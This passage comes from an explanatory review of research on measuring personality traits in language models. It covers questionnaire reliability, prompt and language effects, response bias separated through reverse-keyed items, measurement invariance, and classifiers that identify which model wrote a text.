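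They also showed that a prompt can easily set the scores. Their prompts described a character at one of nine levels of a trait, using 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level correlated with the resulting score at 0.80 or more. With the largest PaLM model, moving from the lowest level to the highest shifted the typical score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4.

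To check the questionnaire scores against the models' writing, the researchers gave the same personality prompts to the largest model they had tested in each of four families and asked for social media posts. A program that estimates personality from writing then rated the posts. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

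A prompt that describes someone as extremely anxious will produce anxious answers and anxious posts, so any model that follows instructions should show a correlation between the two. The prompts also ran from one extreme of each trait to the other, while most people are somewhere in the middle, and a wider range raises correlations. A prompted personality does carry over from a questionnaire to free writing, but this doesn't show whether a model's scores without such a prompt predict anything. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

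### Nine models in two languages

In April 2026, Shao and colleagues gave nine models seven questionnaires with 157 items in all. They used no biographies and asked each model about itself. The models were two versions each of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5, plus DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2. The questionnaires covered the Big Five, moral concerns, Jungian personality types, utilitarian judgement, excuses for wrongdoing, support for social hierarchy, and sadistic impulses. Each model took the full set five times in English and five times in Chinese.

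The models mostly described themselves as kind, conscientious and emotionally stable, and rejected statements that favoured domination or cruelty. They still differed significantly on 19 of the 20 dimensions, or 18 by a test that uses only the ranking of scores. Kimi-K2 scored highest on dominance and opposition to equality. The two Claude models had nearly the same profile, but the two Gemini models, though also from a single developer, clearly differed from each other.

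"Significantly" here means that the differences were large compared with the variation between runs, which was small. To use invented figures, if a model's score varied by 0.05 points from run to run, two models that differed by 0.1 points on a five-point scale would be more than four standard errors apart after ten runs each. The result on 19 dimensions is therefore strong evidence that the models are distinguishable, but most of the differences may be too small to matter to a user.

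Repeatability was high for most models and lowest, though still substantial, for Kimi-K2. One statistic, the intraclass correlation, compares how much a model's answers differ between items with how much they differ between runs. Any model that firmly agrees with being kind and firmly rejects cruelty will get a high value, even if all other models answer the same way. Two runs of the same model were also much closer to each other than runs of different models, which is better evidence of something model-specific. A classifier given an unseen run identified the right model about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

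After retries, 13.32% of the items still had no valid answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate, 37.81%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite the lowest, 1.94%. Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. Kimi-K2, for example, left 34.06% unanswered in English and 6.45% in Chinese. Missing answers were most common on extraversion and emotional stability, where a quarter or more of the items had no answer, and rare on dominance and cruelty. Models seem to answer questions about what is right more readily than questions about their feelings or social life.

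Shao and colleagues treat these missing answers as a result, and the pattern of missing answers alone identified the model 67% to 78% of the time. But missing answers also weaken comparisons of scores, because a dimension's score is the average of only the items the model answered. DeepSeek's and Claude's scores for emotional stability can therefore come from different sets of statements. The missing answers include refusals, judgements that an item does not apply, and badly formatted output. Fedorinina and colleagues could partly separate such causes. They found that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, explicitly refused some questionnaires or asked for more information about the user, while DeepSeek-R1 usually tried to answer but got the format wrong.

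Models also describe themselves more favourably than people do. Shao and colleagues compared models' Big Five scores with those of 603,322 people who had taken the same questionnaire online. The models generally scored higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, and their scores varied less. Extraversion was the only trait on which the models' scores overlapped well with people's.

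Körner, Osterholz and Egloff found much the same in German, according to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, a summary of their 2026 article in *Scientific Reports*. They questioned seven models ten times each and compared them with 70 people. The models described themselves fairly consistently, and as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. The researchers also asked open questions, on topics such as hopes for the future and behaviour under stress, and had ten people rate the answers. The raters scored the models higher than the humans on every trait, especially emotional stability.

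This makes it unlikely that the favourable profile is only a quirk of numbered answer options. But the profile is still a self-description, and post-training could have taught the models to describe themselves favourably. The 70 texts from models also came from only seven respondents, so they cannot show how much models in general vary.

### What changes when the prompt changes

Gupta and colleagues gave the same 300 items to ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2, using three prompts from three earlier studies. One prompt labelled the options with letters, another with numbers, and the third asked for a score from 1 to 5, "with 1 being agree and 5 being disagree". The temperature was close to 0, so the answers varied very little by chance. For most pairs of prompts, the same model's scores differed significantly on all five traits.

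Reversing the order of the answer options or the direction of the scale also changed the scores. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the order did not affect people's results. Some of the effect may come from models misreading an unusual scale. If a model writes 5 to express agreement when 5 means disagreement, an extraverted answer is scored as introverted. That would be a failure to follow instructions rather than a change of personality, but it distorts the score just as much. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

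Tosato and colleagues, who presented their work at a 2026 conference, gave models a Big Five questionnaire and one on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, with the questions in 250 random orders. Their main comparisons covered 23 models with between one billion and 405 billion weights. Larger models answered more consistently, but even the largest had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on a single five-point question.

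Several changes expected to make models' answers more consistent did not help. Rewriting the items to suit a language model, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the variability about the same. Letting a model reason before answering generally increased the variability. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the model reaches different justifications on different runs, which lead to different answers.

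The study's conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour goes beyond the evidence. It did not test people with the same 250 question orders, so there is no human figure to compare with 0.3. Variation on one question is also not the same as variation in a trait. If the shifts on nine questions were independent, their average would vary by only 0.1. They may not be independent in a continuing conversation, because an early answer can influence later ones.

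The continuing conversation also helps to explain why these results differ so much from those of Shao and colleagues. Tosato and colleagues found that reordering the questions adds variability only if the model can see its earlier answers. Shao and colleagues sent each item separately, so order could have no effect. Keeping the conversation history made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights and less variable in the four larger ones.

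Shao and colleagues also tried a second prompt that barely differed from the first. It changed "You are now completing the" questionnaire to "Please complete the following" questionnaire and kept the same answer options. The answers from GPT-5.4 and its smaller version changed little, while those from other models changed more, especially on the moral questionnaire. The second round took place about ten weeks after the first, so the providers may have altered their models in between.

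Switching from English to Chinese also tended to raise the scores for loyalty, authority, purity and dominance, and to lower those for fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The shift varied by model and was smallest for GPT-5.4. Pellert and colleagues had earlier found differences between English and German, with one multilingual model scoring as more agreeable in English. Translation always changes an item slightly, so some of these shifts may come from the translators' choice of words.

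Temperature seems to matter less for personality scales than for clinical ones. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave six models a Big Five questionnaire at several temperatures and found significant differences on four of the five traits. Fedorinina and colleagues found that Big Five scores hardly changed between runs and temperatures, while scores for anxiety and depression varied widely. They measured variation as a percentage of the average score, which exaggerates it on scales where most answers are near zero. Their highest figure for DeepSeek-R1, 223.6%, is what five runs would give if four scored zero and one scored above zero.

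### Repeatable within one protocol

High repeatability and strong effects of the prompt are compatible. Treat a model's score on a trait as a sum of independent parts:

score = M + P + I + E

M is the model's average over all reasonable ways of giving the test. P is the shift that a particular protocol (the wording, answer options, language and context) causes in every model. I is the extra shift that it causes in this model only, and E is random error. Someone who repeats the test under one protocol holds both P and I fixed. The reliability of differences between models is then

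within one protocol: (Var(M) + Var(I)) / (Var(M) + Var(I) + Var(E))

between two protocols: Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(I) + Var(E))

With invented variances of 0.04 for M, 0.05 for I and 0.01 for E, the first figure is 0.9 and the second is 0.4. Each model would score almost the same when retested under the same prompt, but the two prompts would often rank the models differently. P cancels out when researchers compare models under one protocol, but not when they compare a model with human norms.

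M does not appear to be zero. When Shao and colleagues trained a classifier on the English answers, it recognised the models from their Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, and up to 73% in the other direction. Something specific to each model therefore survives translation. The classifier uses the whole set of answers, so its success does not show that any single trait score survives, and M may consist partly of response bias. A researcher who wants to call one model more extraverted than another should at least vary the wording and the order of the options, and report how much the difference between the models changes.

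### Chatbots as therapy clients

Some researchers have used conversations instead of questionnaires. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) interviewed chatbots as if they were therapy clients, which, according to its subtitle, can "reveal internal conflict". The published data consist of 525 sessions and 7,600 coded records, with notes on the evidence for each recurring theme.

Such interviews are best read as case reports. They can show that a model produces accounts of distress when questioned as a client, and repeated sessions can show whether the same themes return. These accounts may matter a good deal to a lonely or troubled user who receives one. But repeated sessions with one model are not equivalent to interviews with separate patients, and they do not show whether the accounts describe anything inside the model.

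The interview supplies much of the model's story, because the role of therapy client implies a past and a problem. Training text is likely to include memoirs, case histories and fiction about suffering machines, so a model has plenty of material for playing that role, just as it could vividly describe a lighthouse keeper's loneliness without having kept a lighthouse.

Checkable details are more informative than vivid ones. If a model describes events in its training, its developer can compare the account with the records. Researchers could also ask the same model to play a contented client in an interview. If it described a happy past just as fluently and consistently, the conflict in the first set of interviews would most likely have come from the role.

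## Separating traits from response bias

Shao and colleagues tested nine models and found distinct, repeatable profiles, but a consistent tendency to agree or disagree with items could also produce such profiles. Researchers can measure how much of a profile comes from that tendency by using reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts against the trait.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists had a version of this problem long before language models, whenever they moved a test from one country or language to another. The condition they check is measurement invariance. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, apply it to people and models:

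F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

Here θ is the respondent's level on the trait, g is the respondent's group, and F is the probability of an answer of x or lower. The equation has to hold for every answer, trait level and group. Once you know how extraverted a respondent is, also knowing whether it is a person or a model should not help you predict its answer.

Researchers usually test a simpler, linear version:

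answer = α + λθ + ε

The intercept α is the answer expected at θ = 0, the loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε is noise. Suppose people's answers to an extraversion item follow 3 + 0.8θ, where θ is the number of standard deviations from the human average. If models follow the same rule but with an intercept of 3.6, a model of average extraversion will answer 3.6, and the human scoring will place it 0.75 standard deviations above average. If the loading is zero for models, their answers contain no information about extraversion, though the scoring will still produce a number.

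Invariance comes in degrees. The weakest form requires that the same items group into the same factors in both populations. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and the strictest form adds equal noise. Comparing average scores requires scalar invariance or, for answers on a graded scale, a matching condition on the thresholds between options. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) states that direct comparisons between groups cannot be interpreted until someone has shown this level of invariance. This applies to any claim that a model is more agreeable or less anxious than people.

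### Looking for human factors in models' answers

Sühr and colleagues began with reverse-keyed items. They gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. For each respondent, they recoded the reverse-keyed items and subtracted their average from the average of the forward-keyed items. A respondent that answers by content should get about 0, and one that always picks 5 gets 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 got 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got about 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of people's, which is unusual but within the human range.

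Their second experiment tested whether models' answers to another questionnaire, the BFI-2, have the five-factor structure found in people. Each model answered as 100 personas, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga. In people, items for one trait load mainly on one factor, with forward- and reverse-keyed items loading in opposite directions. None of the models reproduced the five-factor structure, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward- and reverse-keyed items.

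This did not show up in the reliability figures. With all the items in one conversation, Llama 2's average Cronbach's alpha was 0.94, higher than the human 0.87. But a factor model with one factor per trait fitted its answers badly, scoring 0.49 on an index where researchers want at least 0.95. GPT-4 is a less clear case. Its fit was 0.78, almost the same as the human 0.79, but when Sühr and colleagues divided each trait into its three published subscales, the fit rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4.

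Newer models do better on some questionnaires. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. On the part about work engagement, the factor structure of 27 models resembled the human one more closely than it would have if the items had been shuffled, while that of the other ten did not.

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave three OpenAI models two questionnaires about 400 times each, without personas and at temperatures between 0 and 1. They compared the runs with answers from 365 British adults. One was a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire, and the other covered dark traits such as psychopathy and entitlement. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically on every run, which made factor analysis impossible. In the other two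 models, answers to the dark-trait items shared too little variance to contain any factors. On the HEXACO, the expected six-factor model gave impossible correlations (above 1) for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4.

When Peereboom and colleagues derived the factors from the data, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. A response bias would produce this pattern. If a model agrees slightly more readily on some runs than on others, its recoded scores on the reverse-keyed items all drop on those runs, whatever the items are about.

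GPT-3.5's average score for sadistic cruelty was higher than people's, which would look alarming on its own. But runs that scored higher on cruelty also tended to score higher on honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40, compared with −0.33 in people). GPT-4 had the expected negative correlation (−0.22), so a researcher who checked only the scores might have declared the questionnaire valid for GPT-4, even though its factors made no sense.

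Treating repeated runs of one model as a population is problematic. If one person took a questionnaire 400 times, the differences between sessions would reflect mood, attention and chance. They would probably not reproduce the Big Five, which describe how people differ from one another, yet the person would still have a personality. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that honesty should correlate negatively with the dark traits even in a single individual. However, correlations within an individual can differ from those between individuals. For example, people who exercise more tend to have slower resting hearts, while any one person's heart beats faster during exercise. Personas create more variation, but only between characters, as Gupta and colleagues objected.

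### The case against borrowed tests

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026; first posted 2025) conclude more generally from such results that reading a model's score on a psychological test as a human trait is an "ontological error", because the test's makers calibrated it on a particular population. They compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot was dead.

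Response bias helps explain why humanlike scores are so easy to find. On a five-point scale, human averages for the Big Five lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. If a test has equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, a program that gives the same answer to every item will score close to 3, like an ordinary person, because the recoding cancels its answers out. Finding average scores is therefore a weak test of the prediction that models have human personalities.

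Their worked example is the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that factor is 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of the item's variance that the factor explains, 36% in people and 6% in GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure comes from 100 runs of one model, which is also a weakness of the results of Peereboom and colleagues. Sühr and colleagues call this approach disputable.

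The heart monitor comparison assumes part of what is at issue, because we don't know whether models lack lasting dispositions the way a robot arm lacks a pulse. Even without the comparison, anyone who transfers a test to models has to show that it works on them. Sühr and colleagues would rather build new tests by finding out how models differ in their behaviour, writing items for those differences and calibrating the items on a sample of models. They concede that nobody yet knows what a representative sample of models is, or how to keep a test valid when the models change every few months.

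### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided the problem of repeated runs by treating each of 56 different post-trained models as one respondent, without personas. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. The models answered the same 300-item Big Five questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had used, with each item in a new conversation and the temperature set to 0. Meyer and colleagues compared their answers with those of 20,993 people.

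They describe an answer as

response = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and b is its response bias. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

mean of forward items = θ + b

mean of reverse items = 2m − θ + b

These are the raw answers, before any recoding. The trait raises one mean and lowers the other, while the bias moves both in the same direction. Half the difference between the means therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

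trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.6/2 = 3.3, slightly above the midpoint, and its bias is 7.8/2 − 3 = 0.9. A researcher who used only the forward items would report a score of 4.2 and call the model extraverted. One who used only the reverse items would recode 3.6 as 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and call it introverted. With three forward items for every reverse one, the score would be 3.75. (The measure of agreement used by Sühr and colleagues is exactly twice b, so their figures of 0.6 and 1.5 correspond to biases of 0.3 and 0.75.)

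The same equations show what makes respondents differ. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the correlation between the two will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means will be high in some respondents and low in others, and the correlation will be positive. When trait and bias are independent and there are enough items to average out the noise, the correlation is

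ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ))

Rearranging gives the share of the systematic variance that comes from bias:

Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(θ)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that all of this variance comes from the trait, +1 means that all of it comes from bias, and 0 means that each contributes half.

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models (without those that gave one answer throughout) | 20,993 people |
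|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people. Five small or mid-sized models answered all 300 items with the same number, which a psychologist would normally treat as a failure to take the test. Without those five, the models' shares are still about 78% to 87%.

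### Why one-sided questionnaires look reliable

Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 instruments, counting each scale or task that measures one attribute as a separate instrument. Five were the Big Five scales. The other 24, which 1,507 people had taken in an earlier study, measured willingness to take risks through questionnaires and choices between gambles. Choices between gambles can be reverse-keyed too, by making the risky gamble option B in some problems and option A in others. A respondent that prefers risk will then switch letters, while one biased toward the letter B will keep choosing B.

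Across these instruments, models' answers to different items correlated less with each other when more of the items were reverse-keyed. The average correlation between items is the usual basis for claims of internal consistency, and its correlation with the share of reverse-keyed items was −0.95 in models, much stronger than the −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments the average correlation was about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52.

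The response equation explains the pattern. With many items, of which a share p is reverse-keyed, the average covariance between recoded items is

Var(θ) + (1 − 2p)² × Var(b)

The bias term counts in full when every item is forward-keyed (p = 0) and disappears when half are reverse-keyed. With half reverse-keyed, only the trait can make answers consistent across items, and for these models it hardly did. However, the equation treats everything specific to a single item as noise, so the result doesn't rule out differences between models on individual items that remain after bias is removed.

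A high alpha from a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items is almost no evidence of a trait in a model. But Serapio-García and colleagues used a nearly balanced questionnaire, with 40% to 60% of the items for each trait reverse-keyed, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain the alphas in the 0.90s that they found in post-trained models. Those alphas came from personas, and the characters a model plays can evidently differ in traits even if models without a persona hardly do. One base model, however, had negative alphas, which is what response bias produces on a balanced test.

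Meyer and colleagues checked several other explanations. They varied whether a model could see earlier items, how they extracted the answer, and the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions, though they ran the proprietary models in only one. It was about the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. Leaving out the negated items barely changed the Big Five results, even though language models often mishandle negation and many reverse-keyed items contain a "not".

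The figure of −0.95 is probably less precise than its confidence interval (−0.98 to −0.90) suggests, because many of the 29 instruments are subscales of the same questionnaire and many of the 56 models belong to the same families. Meyer and colleagues also note in their methods that, in one gambling task, the position of the risky option varied with whether the gamble was about gains or losses. A model that took more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as people commonly do, would therefore seem to favour a position. These problems are unlikely to reverse such a strong result.

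### How far the conclusion reaches

The bias share is relative, so it rises when bias grows or when respondents differ less in the trait. For example, bias might have a standard deviation of 0.2 points in each of two groups, while trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. The bias share would then be 0.04/0.29, or 14%, in the first group and 0.04/0.05, or 80%, in the second. These figures are invented, but they come close to the real contrast between people and models, even though bias is the same in both groups. Companies train their assistants toward a similar helpful and even-tempered manner, so small trait differences between models would be unsurprising. If every model were equally and reliably agreeable, the bias share for agreeableness would be 100%, even though every model had the trait.

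Many of the models were also more biased than people in absolute terms, so small trait differences are only part of the explanation. Averaged over the instruments that allow the comparison, bias was 0.48 for the open models, 0.23 for the proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person. Meyer and colleagues averaged thousands of people to remove noise, but this also let the biases of those who tend to agree and those who tend to disagree cancel out, so the human figure understates how biased individuals are. When they compared models with individual people, the proprietary models' typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median on openness and extraversion. Their statement that even the most capable models remain outside the human range is therefore too strong for two of the five traits.

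Most of the models tested were also far from the frontier. Among the open models, bias fell only slightly with size, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25. None was statistically significant, but with 46 models a correlation must reach about 0.29 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The ten proprietary models still showed positive correlations between forward and reverse means, though weaker than in the open models. Meyer and colleagues consider ten models too few for separate conclusions. We still don't know whether differences between the leading models come mostly from bias, which matters more to users than the result for a model with one billion parameters.

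It is also unclear whether b measures only response bias. Meyer and colleagues define it as a tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of content, but b is also affected by anything else that moves answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items in the same direction. A model might reject "I like to go to parties" because it never goes to parties, and reject "I avoid crowds" because it never encounters crowds. Both answers would depend on the content, yet the formula would count them as a bias toward disagreeing. The models had to choose an option on the scale, but when Shao and colleagues let models mark items as inapplicable, about 13% of the items ended without a valid answer.

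Meyer and colleagues accept that many items written for humans assume a body or a will, and that tests better suited to models might yield stable profiles. They warn against concluding that models have no dispositions at all. They also argue that training models to please does not fully explain the bias, because such training should make models lean toward agreement, and some models in the panel leaned toward disagreement. Answering in a socially desirable way would raise agreeableness scores and lower neuroticism scores, and the equation would count that as trait.

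Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found a bias other than yea-saying, in five models answering questions about English legal texts. When a question named two options, GPT-4o chose the second 1,265 times out of 3,394. When asked only whether the first option was right, it answered "no" 2,145 times. When asked whether it disagreed with the first option, it answered "yes" 1,918 times, although its original choices implied only 1,265. The other four models shifted the same way. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts better fit a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes.

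The biases were also fairly stable. A model that leaned toward one end of the scale on one part of a questionnaire tended to do so on the other parts, though this consistency was weaker between questionnaires and tasks. This is in tension with the paper's claim that the profiles are "not properties of the models themselves", because a stable bias is also a property of a model, even if it isn't extraversion or a taste for risk. The evidence counts against the claim that the scores show a trait, but not against the weaker claims that models can be told apart and give repeatable answers.

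The obvious remedy is to use balanced tests and report the forward and reverse means separately. Writing good reversed items takes a lot of work, so Meyer and colleagues suggest keeping the existing wording and reversing the order of the answer labels on half the items. Nobody has yet tested this method.

### Tests written for models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used statements about models' own habits instead of borrowed items. The statements covered habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding unasked-for disclaimers, and about half were reverse-keyed. The study found five factors in one half of the runs and the same five in the other half. Forward- and reverse-keyed items within a factor differed by at most 0.22 points, so the response bias was modest. But two of the factors, boldness and verbosity, ended up with hardly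 any reverse-keyed items, which leaves them open to the objection of Meyer and colleagues. The test also included short scenarios with a choice of responses. Models' rankings on the direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios about the same habits (an average correlation of −0.07), so new items alone evidently don't produce traits that hold across formats.

Another approach uses questionnaire items written for humans but not the human scoring. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) looked for patterns in models' answers to 45 questionnaires and found that one component, which it called the Pinocchio dimension, explained 47.1% of the variance between models. Models at one end of this dimension describe themselves as having feelings, inner speech and bodily sensations.

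*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) splits that component in two. Scale A covers claims that assistants learn to avoid, such as distress or a wish for power, and scale B covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. The paper cites the results of Meyer and colleagues but argues that the failure of human constructs does not rule out stable patterns specific to models. In 41 models, scores on three versions of the same scale with no shared wording correlated at 0.84, while scores on different scales correlated at 0.27. Scores taken eight months apart correlated at 0.93.

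In their data, the quarter of models with the lowest A scores agreed with distress items at a level of 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person. For the highest quarter, the figures were 0.54 and 0.58. A habit of choosing low numbers would have carried over from one role to the other, so the low-scoring models were declining to claim distress for themselves. A researcher who analysed only the answers they gave as themselves could mistake some of that for response bias.

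Yea-saying still affects these scores. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, and raw scores correlate at about 0.6 with a separate index of agreement. In a second study of 206 models with public weights, the correlation between A and B fell from 0.36 to 0.03 when Plisiecki and colleagues adjusted for that index. This suggests that the two scales measure different things. However, the index has only four items, and Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for a bias does not remove it.

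The second study included 67 models tested both before and after post-training. Scores on B rose in 62 of them, and the average change across all 67 was 0.20. A general increase in agreement would have raised A as well, but A rose by only 0.04. The base models had to answer in a different format, which may account for some of the change. Plisiecki and colleagues also tested metric invariance between base and post-trained models, and it failed, which shows that even a test built for language models can measure one kind of model differently from another. The loadings on B were nearly equal in the two groups (0.65 and 0.64), but those on A were weaker in base models (0.61 against 0.70).

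## Telling models apart by their answers

Questionnaire studies measure how much of a given trait each model has. Other researchers instead test whether a model can be identified from its answers. This tests the weakest of the four claims, that a model is distinguishable. The results are strong, but it is harder to say what kind of difference the answers reveal.

### Naming the source of a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, sent the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, using 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it. The classifier, a language model adapted to identify which of the five wrote a given text, was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

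Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. It was 37.9% for a single model run at five temperatures, where guessing would give 20%. The patterns the classifier recognises therefore seem to depend much more on the trained model than on the sampling settings.

To find out what gives the models away, Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

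| What the classifier saw | Accuracy, five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters only, in random order | 39.1% |
| Headings, lists and other formatting only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

The classifier still did well when the words were shuffled, which destroys the grammar and the argument but keeps the vocabulary. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the" and "and" less than the other models. The classifier was about 50% accurate when given only the first token of an answer.

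### Style or judgement?

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) object to the 97% result because models can be told apart by their style even when the substance of their answers is the same. Similarly, anyone could learn to tell apart letters from two financial advisers who recommend the same investments to every client, if one always opened with "Certainly!" and used bullet points while the other wrote plain paragraphs. Kriegmair and Wulff regard stock phrases and formatting as the machine counterpart of response styles in questionnaires.

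Some of the signal has even less to do with character. When Suzuki and colleagues looked at which tokens identified six public base models, one stood out for writing "XXXX", which often masks email addresses and phone numbers. The string probably came from the way the model's developer cleaned the training text.

Sun and colleagues take the results on paraphrases and translations as evidence that the models also differ in content. But a paraphrase keeps the length of an answer, the order of its points and its level of detail, which are all partly matters of style. A summary removes more of this, and the classifier still did almost three times as well as guessing. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried to remove even more of the style from the answers of eight models from different families. They had another model paraphrase each answer, then cut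 its opening and ending and removed all formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 55.9%, against 12.5% for guessing. So style accounts for much of the accuracy, though probably not all of it.

A model can also pick up another model's recognisable way of answering. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. These models' way of answering came largely from the example answers in their post-training.

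Models from the same developer also seem to keep a similar style from one version to the next. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their attribution program on kinds of text and model versions it had not seen, and it still identified the right source 74% of the time.

### Ten models rate 100,000 words

Kriegmair and Wulff looked for a task that leaves almost no room for style. They showed a model one word and asked for a single number, such as how concrete the word is on a scale from 1 to 5, or how feminine or masculine it is from 1 to 7. They took 14 such scales from research on people, including scales for the five senses, emotion, humour, morality and the age at which people learn a word. Ten post-trained models with public weights rated 107,083 words on every scale, five times each at temperature 1, which produced 74.9 million usable ratings.

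They split each rating into five parts:

rating = mean + word effect + model bias + idiosyncrasy + noise

The mean is the average of all ratings on the scale. The word effect is how far a word's average rating across all models is above or below that mean, and the bias is how far one model's average rating across all words is above or below it. Idiosyncrasy is the part of a model's usual rating of a word that the mean, the word effect and the bias don't explain. Noise is the variation between a model's repeated ratings of the same word.

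Suppose model 1 rates two words 6 and 3, and model 2 rates them 4 and 5, with no noise. The overall mean is 4.5. Both models average 4.5, so neither is biased. The first word averages 5 and the second 4, which gives word effects of +0.5 and −0.5. The ratings then break down as follows, in the order mean, word effect, bias, idiosyncrasy:

| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 = 4.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 | 3 = 4.5 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 |
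| Model 2 | 4 = 4.5 + 0.5 + 0 − 1 | 5 = 4.5 − 0.5 + 0 + 1 |

Once the word effect is removed, the whole difference between the models is idiosyncrasy. If model 1 had answered 6 and 5 and model 2 had answered 4 and 3, the word effects would be the same, but the whole difference would be bias, because model 1 would be a point too high on both words and model 2 a point too low.

In the real data, idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for valence (how positive or negative a word is) to 34.0% for gender association. The word effect accounted for 32.1%, which leaves about half for bias and noise together. (Kriegmair and Wulff confusingly call the word effect "Trait", although it describes the words rather than the models.) These are shares of the variance in single ratings. Averaging each model's five ratings of a word would remove most of the noise and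 raise idiosyncrasy's share.

The researchers also simulated ratings with no idiosyncrasy, 100 times for each scale, and ran the same analysis on them. It attributed less than 0.033% to idiosyncrasy, so the 16.9% for the ten models reflects real disagreement about particular words rather than an artifact of the method.

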